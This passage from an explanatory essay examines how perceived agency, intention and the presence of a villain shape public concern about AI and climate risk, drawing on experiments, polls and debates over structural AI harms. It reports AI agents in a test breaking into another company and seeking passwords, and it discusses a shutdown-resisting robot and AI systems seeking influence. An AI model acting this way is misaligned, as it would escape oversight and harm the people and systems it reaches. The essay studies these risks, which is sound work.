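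A description can name both causes without suggesting hatred or a wish for freedom, for example, "While trying to pass a test, AI agents that OpenAI was running without its usual safeguards broke into another company." Readers then have reason to ask about the test, the agents and the safeguards, while "misconfiguration" points them only to the settings and "rogue AI" only to the agents.

### Testing the words

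Experiments could test whether calling the behavior a "bug" or a "strategy" changes what people expect. The wording experiments described earlier compared names such as "algorithm" and "computer program", or made the AI the subject of a sentence. None compared "bug" with "strategy" or asked participants whether a problem would return after a repair.

Researchers could use the boat race to find out. Half of the participants would read about a program that keeps learning from its score. The others would read about one that never learns and circles in the lagoon because a programmer typed the wrong coordinates. Within each half, some would see the circling called a "bug" and others a "strategy". Everyone would then learn that the designers had closed the lagoon and estimate how likely the boat was to go in circles somewhere else. They would also choose between letting the designers continue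 after the repair and requiring outside tests before anyone used the program to steer a real boat.

The researchers could run both programs after the repair, so they would know the right answers. If "strategy" made people expect more circling from both boats, the word would only have made them more suspicious. If it made them expect more circling only from the boat that learns, it would have helped them tell an optimizer from a typing error.

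## Threats without an enemy: the comparison with climate change

People may recognise a danger but not be alarmed by it if nobody seems to intend it. In *If only gay sex caused global warming*, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert (2006) gave this as one reason why Americans worried more about terrorism than about climate change. He argued that the human brain responds to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, immediate and sudden, and that terrorism has all four of these features while global warming has none.

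Gilbert wrote that global warming "lacks a mustache", meaning that it has no villain. It also doesn't break the kind of moral rule that makes people angry or disgusted, since societies have such rules about food and sex but not about atmospheric chemistry. It threatens people's long-term future more than their immediate future, and it happens slowly. Gilbert compared it to a refrigerator whose hum rises in pitch over several weeks without anyone noticing.

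The essay was an argument with examples, not a study. In Random House's blog post *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), Gilbert recalled that a newspaper editor had asked him why people weren't more upset about global warming, and the answers came to him quickly. Three days after the Los Angeles Times published the essay, James Hughes posted Gilbert's text to a mailing list on existential risks, dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Tyler Emerson forwarded it the same day to SL4, a list for discussing advanced AI and other future technologies.

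### Separating intention from the other three

Only the first of the four features concerns an enemy, and most of Gilbert's examples change several features at once. He says that people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody, than about influenza, which kills 250,000 to 500,000 people a year. But influenza is also familiar, and most people who catch it recover. A better example is his claim that few people would remember the date if lightning had brought down two aeroplanes on a New York skyscraper. That crash would be as sudden and deadly as a terrorist attack, and would lack only the intention and the moral offence. But nobody has observed such a case, so Gilbert is guessing how people would react.

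Gilbert returned to the subject in a 2019 radio interview, KSJD's *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains*. He said that if climate change were an Iranian plot, Americans would be dropping nuclear bombs. This example changes who bears the burden of the remedy as well as who is to blame. Americans could try to stop a plot by attacking someone else, but to stop climate change they have to alter how they travel and heat their homes. They might respond more strongly to the plot for that reason alone.

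The psychologist Elke Weber (2020) reports evidence in *Seeing Is Believing* that separates the features better. One of her doctoral students had people rate a long list of hazards for dread. Climate change scored far below the average, whether the researchers called it "climate change" or "global warming". Extreme weather and natural disasters scored high, although nobody intends them either.

The table adds these results to Gilbert's examples. The "yes" and "no" entries are rough judgements. The alarm entries for terrorism and influenza are Gilbert's impressions, and the other two come from the dread ratings.

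| Threat | Intentional | Morally offensive | Immediate | Sudden | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack | yes | yes | yes | yes | high |
| Extreme weather | no | no | yes | yes | high |
| Influenza | no | no | yes | no | low |
| Climate change | no | no | no | no | low |

In these four cases, alarm goes with suddenness rather than intention. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but the second row shows that people can dread a threat with no enemy behind it. So the lack of an enemy can't by itself explain why they dread climate change so little.

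### The same harm, intended or not

Experiments can hold the harm constant and change only whether it was intended. Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, began with a story about a chief executive whose poor investment cost his employees part of their pay. Eighty people took part, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had invested badly on purpose so that employees would work harder for future profits. The second group thought the pay cut did more damage to the employees and their families, although the loss was the same.

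That judgement may be reasonable, because a deliberate cut is also an insult and may signal more to come. The next two studies are harder to explain this way. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, participants read about a town short of water, then saw a rapid series of losses, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, and estimated the total. Those who believed a drought had caused the shortage came within about $100 of the right answer, while those who believed a man had deliberately diverted the water overestimated by about $2,200.

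The error persisted when participants could earn money for accuracy. It also persisted when they could enter a separate sum to punish the man, so they were not just adding a fine to the total. However, the studies compared a deliberate act with a drought, so the error may be partly due to a person being involved at all.

Ames and Fiske attribute the effect to a wish to blame. Once they took account of how much participants wanted to blame someone, intention made no further difference to the estimates. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a participant who already thinks the damage is large may want to blame someone more.

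Replications of other online experiments also give reason to expect a smaller effect. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated 26 online experiments first published between 2015 and 2018, including one from a follow-up paper, Ames and Fiske's *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*. Fourteen replications succeeded, and the effects across all 26 averaged 45% of their original size. If the $2,200 error shrank in the same proportion, it would be about $1,000.

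Intention changes blame much more than it changes estimates of damage. In *Moral contamination*, participants judged someone who had knocked a child over and broken the child's arm. They rated blame at 6.64 on average if the person had done it on purpose and 0.88 if not, a difference of about five standard deviations. A campaign that supplies a villain might therefore make people far angrier without making them think the problem is much bigger.

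### Human-made is not the same as intended

*Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments comparing reactions to human-caused and natural hazards. Participants judged the same outcome, such as a number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when people had caused it than when nature had. Oil spills are usually accidents, so this effect doesn't require an enemy. Participants also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. Both technologies are made by people who intend no harm, so the difference must have come from feelings participants already had about them.

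Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, asked 185 people, mostly undergraduates, to compare ten pairs of equally severe misfortunes, one with a mainly natural cause and the other with a mainly artificial one. In all ten pairs, significantly more people preferred the natural version. Five of the pairs also show how the presence of an attacker affects this preference.

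| Misfortune | Natural cause | Artificial cause | Preferred natural | Preferred artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | hiking | car accident | 125 | 30 |
| Severe rash | poison ivy | formaldehyde | 131 | 9 |
| Evacuation of a town | volcano | power plant accident | 115 | 9 |
| Puncture wound | dog bite | stabbing | 114 | 26 |
| Paralysis | dart frog | nerve gas | 71 | 21 |

The stabbing and the nerve gas don't stand out, as they would if people objected mainly to having an enemy. Among people who had a preference, 81% chose the dog bite over the stabbing, the same share chose the hiking accident over the car crash, and 94% chose poison ivy over formaldehyde. The comparison is rough, because a dog is an attacker too and the pairs differ in many other ways.

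Rudski and colleagues asked another 91 people how responsible a perpetrator seemed in each case and how much outrage they felt. The preference for natural causes remained after the researchers controlled for these answers, although an analysis of only ten pairs can't rule out much.

Climate change is an awkward case for these experiments because humans cause it but experience it as weather. Based on Siegrist and Sütterlin's results, someone who accepts that emissions cause climate change should mind a flooded street more than someone who thinks the climate is changing naturally. Their beliefs about the cause would explain the difference, since both have the same kind of brain and face the same flood.

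### Many people are alarmed

Concern about climate change varies greatly between countries, and in the United States between supporters of the two main parties. *Climate Change Is Morally Repugnant*, a blog post written soon after Gilbert's essay, objects that a theory of how people perceive risk has to account for those who are alarmed as well as those who aren't. It adds that whether a risk has a culprit, or is morally offensive, depends on a person's outlook. Many environmentalists already saw faces behind climate change, including President Bush, oil company executives and the drivers of large cars.

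The objection is right that a bias shared by everyone can't by itself explain why people differ. But Gilbert could keep the bias and give up the claim that climate change has no enemy. If everyone responds strongly to culprits but only some people see one in climate change, concern will vary. Gilbert would then need to explain separately why only some people see a culprit. Weber's partial explanation is that people hold on to beliefs that others in their group openly share, and overlook evidence against them.

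Gilbert's account of immediacy also explains some of the variation. Farmers with ruined crops have no more of an enemy than anyone else, but when his interviewer mentioned them, Gilbert replied that people whom climate change already affects are the ones "up in arms".

Much inaction needs no psychological bias at all. Suppose that spending $100 today prevents $1,000 of damage in 50 years. If people value money less by 3% for each year they have to wait, the benefit is worth

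1,000 / 1.03⁵⁰ ≈ $228

today, so the spending is worthwhile for society as a whole. But if 1,000 people share the benefit equally, the one who pays gets back about 23 cents. She may be very worried about the climate and still leave the $100 in her bank account. Giving climate change a villain would not alter this calculation unless it made other people contribute or made the remedy cheaper.

Governments can solve this problem by requiring everyone to contribute, and they don't always need the public to be alarmed first. Weber mentions British Columbia's carbon tax and New York's ban on smoking in public places as policies that were unpopular at first but became popular within a year or two.

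### Supplying a villain

Some campaigners have given climate change an enemy. After journalists reported in 2015 that Exxon's scientists had warned the oil company about global warming decades earlier, activists adopted the slogan "Exxon Knew". The Swedish campaigner Greta Thunberg accused world leaders at the United Nations of talking about money while people were dying. When an interviewer asked Gilbert whether accusations like hers worked, he said "Of course" and challenged the interviewer to name another 16-year-old whose speech they would be discussing. Her fame is evidence that an accusation draws attention to the person who makes it, but it doesn't show that listeners became more worried about the climate or used less fuel.

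The experiments on harm don't fill this gap, because none named a company as the cause of climate change and then measured concern or action. Research on moral appeals gives little reason to expect that naming one would help. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a database of repeated studies, lists one failed replication of a 2016 paper by Wolsko and colleagues on how moral framing affects attitudes to climate change. But that paper tested appeals to shared values, and accusing a company may work differently.

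Having a villain to blame could also have a drawback. Weber argues that fear and guilt get people's attention but are poor motives for a long effort, because people want to be rid of the feeling and often stop after one protective step. She first noticed this among farmers in Illinois, who tended to rely on a single measure against climate change when several were available. Anger at a company might last longer than fear, or it might end when the company pays a fine.

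People who see a villain can also mistake its goal. An oil company aims to sell fuel at a profit, and warming is a side effect, just as excluding women could be a side effect of the goal AeonTech's hiring algorithm pursues. Someone who thinks the oil company wants a hotter planet will be puzzled when it supports a climate policy that also raises its profits.

### From the climate to software

Climate change is not an optimizer, because sea ice, clouds and carbon dioxide affect one another without having an objective. A person who sees no goal in a heatwave is correct, so weak alarm about the climate can't be the result of failing to detect a goal-directed system. At most, it is evidence of how people respond to a danger they know about but don't see as an enemy.

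That could still matter for software, after people have recognised its goal. A viewer might understand that her recommender optimizes for watch time and remain calm because it bears her no ill will. The harm experiments suggest that recognising the goal would not change how much damage she sees. Ames and Fiske's effect depends on a wish to blame, and many people in the experiments with runaway trains refused to blame a machine at all, so she might add up the hours she lost as accurately as participants added up the cost of the drought.

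The comparison with climate change holds better for slowness. If a recommender lengthened a viewer's evening session by 10 seconds each day, after a year she would be watching for about an hour longer each evening, though no single evening would seem different from the one before. Gilbert's refrigerator example describes the same effect. The change would be hard to notice for the same reason even if the recommender had a face.

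Other AI harms are neither slow nor distant. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so within days of their tests restarting. AI is also artificial, so people can't regard its harms as natural, like those from lightning or poison ivy. Siegrist and Sütterlin's evidence suggests that people will judge AI harms more severely than natural ones, even if they never think of the software as having a goal.

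The biggest difference is who can act. Billions of people burn fuel, including those who worry about it, whereas a small number of companies build the most capable AI systems and the largest recommenders. These companies are easy to identify, and they can often act quickly. A platform can change the weight on watch time in an afternoon, but carbon dioxide already in the air would keep temperatures high for centuries even if emissions stopped tomorrow. Some actions by AI companies are also hard to undo, however, because a company can't recall a model once it has let the public download it.

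When people can name someone responsible, they may also focus on the wrong harms. Ames and Fiske suggest that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing intended harms, such as terrorist attacks, when the money would do more good elsewhere. With AI, an executive's plan to attract teenagers could anger the public more than a loss of sleep that nobody at the company planned, even if the lost sleep did more harm.

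## How perceived agency affects beliefs about AI risk

People who see AI as an agent might worry about it more, and they might also worry about the wrong systems. For example, they could fear a chatbot that seems to make plans and overlook a more dangerous trading program that doesn't talk. Experiments have tested whether seeing AI as an agent affects how much people worry, but the evidence about which dangers they have in mind comes mostly from polls, which rarely cover particular kinds of software.

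### An assistant that switches itself on

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant". In one version, Corion could turn itself on at any time and once stopped its calculations to read about wind. In the other, it stayed off until somebody needed it. Participants then said how harmful they thought AI was and whether they supported bans on advanced AI.

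The story made Corion seem much more autonomous, raising its rating from 12 to 75 on a 100-point scale in the first experiment. It changed perceived harm much less.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm (d) | p-value for harm | p-value for support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 741 | about 0.24 | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1,451 | about 0.11 | 0.043 | 0.94 |

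The values for experiments 3 and 4 are conversions from the published test statistics. Experiment 2 varied only whether Corion could feel. Perceived harm was higher when it could (d = 0.32), but the ability to feel had no significant effect in the two larger experiments.

Because participants read a randomly assigned version, the autonomy text must have caused the extra worry. The harm questions were about "robots/AIs" in general, so reading about one assistant made people slightly more worried about every kind of AI, including kinds that have nothing in common with Corion.

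It is less clear whether worry leads people to support regulation. In all four experiments, people who saw more harm in AI were more likely to support bans (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). A general dislike of technology could produce both answers, so the correlations don't show that one causes the other.

The lack of an effect on support for bans doesn't rule out a causal link either. If extra worry increased that support as much as the correlations suggest, the effect would be about 0.28 × 0.51 = 0.14 in experiment 1 and 0.11 × 0.58 = 0.06 in experiment 4, both too small for experiments of this size to detect reliably. One question was also about banning AI-enhanced humans, which has little to do with an office assistant. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which describing robots as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research.

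### Human-likeness and trust

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) predicts that how human a chatbot seems will affect how risky people think it is, but doesn't predict the direction of the effect. It focuses on how human the chatbot feels to each user, because people react differently to the same design. Researchers can't randomly assign that feeling as they can a design, so a correlation between it and perceived risk may have another cause. For example, a trusting person may both find a chatbot humanlike and see little risk in it.

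Trust may also depend on which human qualities people see in an AI. In a 2025 study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, people who attributed more intelligence to a language model tended to take more of its advice, while those who attributed more capacity for experience tended to take less. These are also correlations, but they raise doubts about Crook's argument that recognising an agent makes people careful. The study's measure of intelligence included planning, so users who see a model as a capable planner may become less careful.

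### What people say they fear

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The last column of the table is a rough judgement about each harm and does not come from the poll.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Americans who see a high risk | Would the AI need a goal of its own? |
|---|---|---|
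| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | no, a criminal could direct it |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | no |
| People can no longer make decisions without AI | 62% | no |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% | no |
| Humans become extinct | 33% | in the best-known scenarios, yes |

The most common fears about AI don't depend on seeing it as an agent. Misinformation is one example. In August 2025, 77% of Americans feared that people could use AI to cause political chaos, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*.

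More people worry about humans using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own, though some worry about both. When asked to choose in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using it to harm others.

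A person can picture AI dramatically and still worry mainly about something else. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, mentioned the killer robots of the film "Terminator", but his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks that run day and night.

Answers about extinction vary enormously with the question:

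- 73% are at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll.
- 33% see a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll.
- 17% think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, in a Politico poll that The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes.
- Only 9–16% in each Western country put robots or AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction when YouGov offered a list. Nuclear war came first.

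People can also worry about AI without treating it as a priority. In a poll of voters published by the magazine The Argument in summer 2026, about a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues.

These polls don't show whether people worry too little about recommenders or trading programs, because none included a question about how dangerous such programs are. The closest question was about ability. In YouGov's spring survey (2026), 31% of Americans thought AI was better than professionals at generating personalised recommendations, and 27% thought it was worse. People who think a recommender works badly may not expect it to change their habits, but the survey didn't measure this.

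### Before and after the summer of 2026

If people had failed to imagine software pursuing a goal against its owners' wishes, the agent break-ins disclosed between July and September 2026 should have alarmed them. But few pollsters asked the same question before and after. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports Quinnipiac's results from March, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed on 20 September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares September with 2023.

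| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |

Quinnipiac's figure barely changed. The Reuters/Ipsos result was its highest since March, but if both samples had about 1,277 people, a change would have to be nearly 4 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The August Reuters/Ipsos poll was also taken after OpenAI had disclosed the July break-in, so it doesn't show what people thought before that news. The rise among liberals is large, but it covers three years, and news of the break-ins reached conservatives as well.

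General concern about AI was rising long before the incidents. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. In Australia, the share who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits also rose, from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

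The September polls also came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction and leaders of AI companies called for a slower pace. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news about those calls. Even a large jump would therefore have been hard to attribute to the agents.

The incidents may still have changed what people think of agents in particular. The best measure would be Quinnipiac's question that has people choose between human users and autonomous agents, but the September poll includes no earlier figures for comparison.

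People's views of AI companies did worsen before the summer. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026. By September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People seem to hold AI's makers responsible more than they fear a machine with its own plans, although the same person can do both.

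### The argument that people project human drives

Some well-known sceptics think fear of AI comes from seeing too much agency in it. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that stories about machines taking over project the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence. He held that being intelligent is different from wanting power. Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made an evolutionary version of this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that intelligence helped individuals among our primate ancestors to dominate others, so people now expect intelligence to come with a drive to dominate. AI did not evolve by competing for mates and status, so in their view it has no reason to acquire that drive unless somebody builds it in.

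This argument combines a claim about machines with a claim about the people who fear them. The usual objection to the claim about machines is that a system can seek power without any drive to dominate, because money, computing time and access are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop people from switching it off because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. In a 2019 exchange, LeCun answered that designers would have to be very foolish to leave safeguards out of such a machine's objective.

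Pinker and LeCun's view would be hard to defend if capable systems with many different goals took resources or resisted shutdown when nobody had trained or told them to. The July agents provide some evidence of this, since many sought passwords or shared infrastructure, though apparently to pass a test rather than to rule anyone. But they may have been repeating habits that training had rewarded. Evidence that agents never rewarded for such habits rarely take more access than they need would support Pinker and LeCun.

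The claim about people is easier to test. If projection drives the fear, descriptions of AI with feelings and motives should frighten people most. Describing Corion as having feelings had no consistent effect on fear, and describing it as autonomous had a small one. Participants weren't projecting these traits anyway, because the text had told them what Corion was like. The polls are stronger evidence against the claim as a general explanation. People can fear losing their jobs to driverless trucks without believing that the trucks have motives.

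### Harm without a villain

Other writers worry that people will wait for a hostile machine and miss a danger that doesn't involve one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described such a danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at raising whatever people can measure, such as the number of crimes that police record as solved, but less good at achieving what they want, such as safety. As software gets better at raising the measures, companies and governments rely on them more, and people find it harder to tell whether their lives are improving. The essay also describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, so some of the danger it describes still comes from AI opponents.

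Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes processes that continue no matter which person, company or program carries out each step. Suppose two companies start out the same size. The first requires a manager to approve its software's decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the second skips this approval and grows by 10%. The first company's share of their combined business falls from 50% to 28% after 20 years and to 9% after 50, even though nobody decided to remove human managers from the economy. If a government closed the second company, another that skipped approval could take its place.

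A market like this selects for growth, which makes it an optimizer. An observer who looks for a scheming program inside it would correctly conclude that there is none, but would still miss that the market itself is an optimizer.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might be unable to correct such a trend. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and states do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can do this work, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's influence in another, for example if companies with few human staff use their profits to shape laws.

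Since nothing dramatic has to happen early on, supporters could take any quiet decade as confirmation. These accounts therefore need tests that they could fail:

| Account | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Christiano | Stronger optimization of a measure keeps improving what people wanted, or institutions notice the gap and correct it |
| Critch | Companies that keep human approval grow as fast as others, or restraining one company ends the harm |
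| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions go on serving people whose work they no longer need |

Pensioners look like a counterexample to the last account, because they do no paid work and governments still spend heavily on them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote in states that still depend on workers. A stronger counterexample would be a country that gets most of its revenue from automated companies and still treats its citizens well for decades.

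Sceptics who think people project human motives onto AI and writers who fear structural harm can both accept that watching for a machine with human ambitions is a poor way to find danger. They disagree about whether optimization without such ambitions can do severe harm, and people's perceptions of agency can't settle that question.

### Labels, stated objectives and faces

If people overlook optimizers, companies could make them easier to see. Crook's suggested notices are one way to do it. For a video feed, a company might choose among these invented designs:

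| Design | What a viewer could learn | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "AI recommends these videos" | that software chooses | taking the software for a neutral filter |
| "We set this program to keep you watching. It adapts to what you do." | the objective, who chose it and that the means can change | assuming that watch time is the whole objective |
| A cartoon face that says "I want you to stay!" | that something is steering | believing that the program has feelings, or forgetting the company |

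The Corion experiments suggest that agent-like cues would be a poor way to make people see AI as more harmful, because they do much more to make people believe that AI can feel. In the first experiment, the autonomy text raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations and perceived capacity to feel by 1.30, or about 30 points out of 100, although it did not mention feelings. It also made people more inclined to think that AI deserves respectful treatment.

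In experiments 3 and 4, where the text also stated whether Corion could feel, autonomy raised perceived feeling by only about 0.25 standard deviations. A notice that mentions a program's goal could therefore avoid much of the confusion by adding that the program feels nothing. But viewers may not believe this from the company that profits from the program, and a short label on a feed would have a weaker effect than a page about a machine that picks its own goals.

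Another reason to label a system with a plain sentence rather than a face is that a face might shift blame away from the company. Petersen and Almor found weak evidence that people held a company less responsible when the wording described its AI as the one acting. In "We set this program to keep you watching", "we" refers to the company. People have little trust in AI companies' leaders, so a label is unlikely to make most people forget who is in charge, but a friendly character might gradually do so.

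The disclosed objective also has to be the real one. A company could label a program "to help you find videos you love" when it optimizes almost entirely for watch time. An auditor could check the label by running the channel-removal test described earlier and seeing which measure the program restores. Without such checks, honest and dishonest companies would show similar labels, and viewers might only become more suspicious of all of them.

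Knowing more about a system doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. The Facebook users who learned about the filter, for example, mostly tried to improve their feeds. A test of a label should therefore measure viewing time, as in the experiment proposed earlier for Crook's theory, and ask people whether they think the program has feelings and who is responsible for it.

Labels would do little about the processes that Critch and Kulveit describe, because no single program contains them. The label on each company's software could be accurate while human approval disappeared from the whole industry. People would need statistics to notice such changes, such as the share of large decisions that a person can still reverse, or the share of a government's revenue that comes from people's wages.
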